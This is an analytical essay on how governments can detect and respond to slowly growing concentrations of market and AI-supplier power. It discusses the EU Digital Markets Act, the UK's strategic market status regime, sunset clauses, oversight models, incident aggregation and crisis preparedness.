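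Counts of AI accidents are easier to collect, but a rising count can mean more danger, more use or more press coverage, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and used California's records of miles driven to calculate a rate. They still judged their statistical models inadequate for deciding what stage a risk had reached, and recommend that expert panels decide, using the models as an aid. A measure of concentrated power also needs a denominator. A supplier that handles a million benefit decisions has far more power if the total is two million than if it is fifty million.

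### The Digital Markets Act

Officials can still overlook a good indicator when other matters are more urgent. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses this by attaching legal duties to numerical thresholds, so that officials have to act once a company reaches them.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) came out of frustration with slow cases. In 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, began investigating whether Google's search engine favoured Google's own shopping service. It fined the company in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024. While the case was under way, advisers to the competition commissioner warned that market power in digital markets was "sticky", and an expert group called for rules that would apply in advance. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

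No disaster prompted the proposal for the EU's Digital Markets Act, although the Cambridge Analytica scandal may have helped to get it passed. But the law did not come early. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says digital markets had grown more concentrated over the previous decade.

The DMA covers ten types of service, including search engines, social networks, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if:

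- its turnover in the EU was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states;
- the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

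A company that meets these tests has two months to tell the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that the numbers are misleading, but must supply the evidence. Once designated, it has six months to comply with a list of duties. For example, it must not rank its own services above competitors' or combine people's personal data across services without their consent. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches.

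### What the DMA had achieved by late 2026

By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, and had opened seven investigations into breaches. Two ended in fines (€500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta), one closed after Apple changed its conduct, and four were still open. The Commission reports that smaller browsers have gained users and that more than 40 companies use the new rights to transfer data. It was assessing its own work, but these changes are specific enough for outsiders to check.

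In July 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search still favoured Google's own services, including comparison shopping, the subject of the 2010 investigation (*Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The decision took 28 months, compared with nearly seven years in the earlier case. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million, or 0.13 per cent of the parent company's turnover. A company could easily regard that as a cost of doing business.

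Automatic thresholds bring a company to regulators' attention, but they don't protect enforcement from political pressure. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, cited reports that the Commission was delaying decisions for fear of retaliation by the Trump administration. The Commission eventually fined Google, as Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports, so the threat did not block enforcement altogether.

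Cloud computing exposed a different weakness in the DMA's numerical tests, which Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure do not meet even though they are the two largest cloud services in the EU. Counting users works well for a social network, but a cloud service may have relatively few customers, each of which runs a bank or a ministry on it. The Commission therefore had to use a slower route, and in November 2025 it began investigating whether the two services were important gateways despite the numbers. In June it reached the preliminary view that both qualified, partly because of their "entrenched and durable position" (Commission, quoted in Eunews, 2026). *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that, by 6 December, unnamed sources expected the designations but the Commission had not confirmed them.

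AI services fit the law even less well. The DMA entered into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its list of services doesn't mention chatbots. None of the 23 designated services was a stand-alone AI model or chatbot. The Commission says it already checks AI features inside designated services, and it is considering whether some AI products count as virtual assistants. It has also begun to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI services.

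In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT search users at 159.1 million, more than three times the law's threshold of 45 million. OpenAI must now assess risks and submit to audits. Those duties make its conduct more visible but do little to limit its market position.

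### Britain relies more on judgement

Under the United Kingdom's equivalent, in force since January 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity. To be eligible, the company must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA has up to nine months to decide whether, looking at least five years ahead, the company's market power is substantial and entrenched, and whether its position is strategically significant. The CMA then writes rules for each company it gives this status.

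In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The search designation covered the AI summaries in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

The British test could cover a cloud or AI supplier without millions of direct users, but it also gives officials more room to do nothing. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The weaknesses of the two laws resemble the two sides of the disagreement over drift. Hacker might have predicted that the EU's precise numbers would miss the cloud, as they did, and Britain's discretion allows the neglect that Mahoney and Thelen had in mind.

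### Making legislators decide again

A sunset clause ends a power or rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A British designation, for example, lapses after five years unless the CMA investigates again. The deadline addresses the problem of low priority by putting the subject on the agenda even when nobody is angry.

Legislatures often renew temporary powers by habit. In 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed temporary powers against terrorism. It kept renewing or re-enacting them for a quarter of a century, then made many of them permanent in 2000. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the Iran emergency of 1979 every year. The law also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress hardly ever did so before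 2019.

Temporary laws aren't always renewed. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, and most of Britain's temporary COVID powers ended in 2022. Renewal seems most likely when officials can say that the threat continues and few legislators want to be blamed for the next attack, though a handful of cases can't establish that.

The weapons ban also shows that a sunset clause can work against people who want to restrain power. If a restriction expires by default, its opponents only have to block its renewal. Sunset clauses are therefore safer on grants of power than on limits to it. For example, an AI contract could end after three years unless the agency had shown in a drill that it could do the work without the supplier.

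A compulsory review can bring a slow build-up to attention, but nothing happens if the reviewer recommends no change. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a review every three years. In the first, many respondents asked for the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully, but the European Commission left it unchanged. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* describes the result as enforcing existing rules rather than widening them. Still, the review made the Commission publish its reasons, which critics can quote at the next review in 2029.

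### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators also have to find out what happens between reviews, and in 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of doing so. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In a "fire alarm" system, they give citizens and organised groups the information and legal rights to complain, then respond when somebody does.

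McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend time examining conduct that bothers nobody. People who raise an alarm do much of the searching themselves, and legislators get credit for helping them. A shortage of inspections therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Congress has neglected oversight.

Alarms work best when a harm has victims who know what happened and have a reason to complain, such as a farmer with an unfair freight bill. A ministry's growing dependence on one AI company has no obvious victim until the company uses its position.

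Governments can make some victims easier to identify. If a benefits agency had to tell claimants when software had decided their case, and which company's software it was, lawyers and charities could compare decisions. But the complaints would be about wrong decisions, so an accurate system would draw few of them, however dependent on it the agency became.

Catching slow build-ups therefore requires some patrols. Bank examiners already work this way, and METR's assessment of Anthropic resembled a patrol, except that the company chose to allow it and redacted the most informative evidence. An inspector with legal powers could see more. But patrols cost money every year, even when inspectors find nothing, so they are easy to cut from a budget. Inspectors can also grow close to the firms they inspect.

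### Adding up small events

Inspectors and complainants can both miss a pattern if they judge each event separately. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases. Under one criterion, officials check whether an incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if it does, assess the whole group together.

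One team's criteria escalated five cases, put two on a lower level of alert and discarded three. Combining incidents mattered most for the sexualised fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the team judged that millions together would reach four or five. California's SB 53 doesn't have a rule for combining incidents. One of its triggers is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's DORA, by contrast, makes financial firms combine technology failures that have the same root cause.

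The test was small, and the team was assessing its own design. The team also reports that under a strict reading of the scale, the images did not reach level four in any one category of harm. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the success came from the rule rather than the assessors' judgement.

Some harms have no separate incidents to combine. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the example of the around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger based on the presence of harm would either stay on permanently or never go off. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance.

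That could work for concentrated power, although none of the ten cases dealt with it. The baseline would have to stay fixed. Suppose an alarm sounds when a supplier's share of government decisions rises more than 10 per cent above the previous year's figure. A share that grows by 8 per cent a year would double in nine years without setting it off. If the alarm compared each year with the first, the same growth would set it off in year two.

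Competition law already considers some small steps together. EU merger rules treat several deals between the same two parties within two years as one. A company can avoid that rule by buying from different sellers, but the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers, the large platforms it regulates, to report all their planned acquisitions of digital businesses, however small. The European Commission thought Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff amounted to a merger, so a gatekeeper would probably have to report a similar deal now.

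### False alarms and new firms

An early trigger will often be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 fast-growing AI firms will become entrenched, and that a trigger flags 4 of them but also wrongly flags 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 flagged firms are then real problems. The other 19 might spend on lawyers the money they needed to compete with the largest companies, so the rule could increase concentration.

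Users can lose too. In 2024 Apple delayed several new features in the EU, including its AI tools, and blamed the DMA.

Defenders of early triggers can reply that the first consequence need not be severe. A flagged firm might only have to report its largest public customers once a year, with heavier duties if the figures kept rising. The Commission can also correct mistakes. In 2024 it accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing were not gateways, although both met the numerical tests, and in 2025 it removed Facebook Marketplace from the list. It says firms below the thresholds have no compliance costs.

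The reply is convincing for small firms, but thresholds high enough to spare them also take effect late. Because the DMA requires three years of high user numbers, a service launched in November 2022 could not meet its tests before the end of 2025. The law lets the Commission impose some duties earlier on a company that it expects to become entrenched, but none of the seven gatekeepers was designated that way. Light reporting duties at a low threshold and strict rules at a high one would probably work better than a single threshold.

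### Having a proposal ready

None of these measures helps much if powerful interests can block the next step. Preparing proposals in advance is meant to overcome this obstruction, because opponents are weaker for a short time after a shock. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the newsletter writer gabsherm gives two examples besides the PATRIOT Act. In 2008 Congress approved a bank rescue based largely on a short proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before. When hackers broke into American agencies through SolarWinds software, a government commission had already published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew heavily on those recommendations.

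The prepared text came from inside government in all three cases, as gabsherm notes, so the cases are weak evidence that outside campaigners can do the same. AI companies can also prepare, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

Chatham House suggests drafting international treaties now and leaving the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until governments are ready to bring the treaties into force. That makes it easier to start early, but a treaty about power is most likely to fail on those same questions.

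Governments seem particularly unprepared for concentrated power. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot on which government abilities different AI crises would require. The team judged that existing institutions could improvise parts of a response to biological and cyber threats, but were less able to do so for loss of control or concentrated power. It rated only 13 of 65 abilities and treats its results as tentative. It also preferred scenarios with a clear trigger, which leaves out much of what makes a slow build-up difficult. In one scenario about concentrated power, the team found no emergency ability indispensable, and it suggests that such a problem may not call for an emergency response.

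A crisis can also help people who want more power, as in the ratchet argument. The Treasury's draft of the bank rescue would have let its secretary spend up to $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing the decisions. Congress allowed court review and added outside oversight before passing the law. Legislators who expect an AI emergency could write such limits in advance, along with an expiry date for any new powers and a ban on giving the emergency contract to a supplier the government already can't do without.
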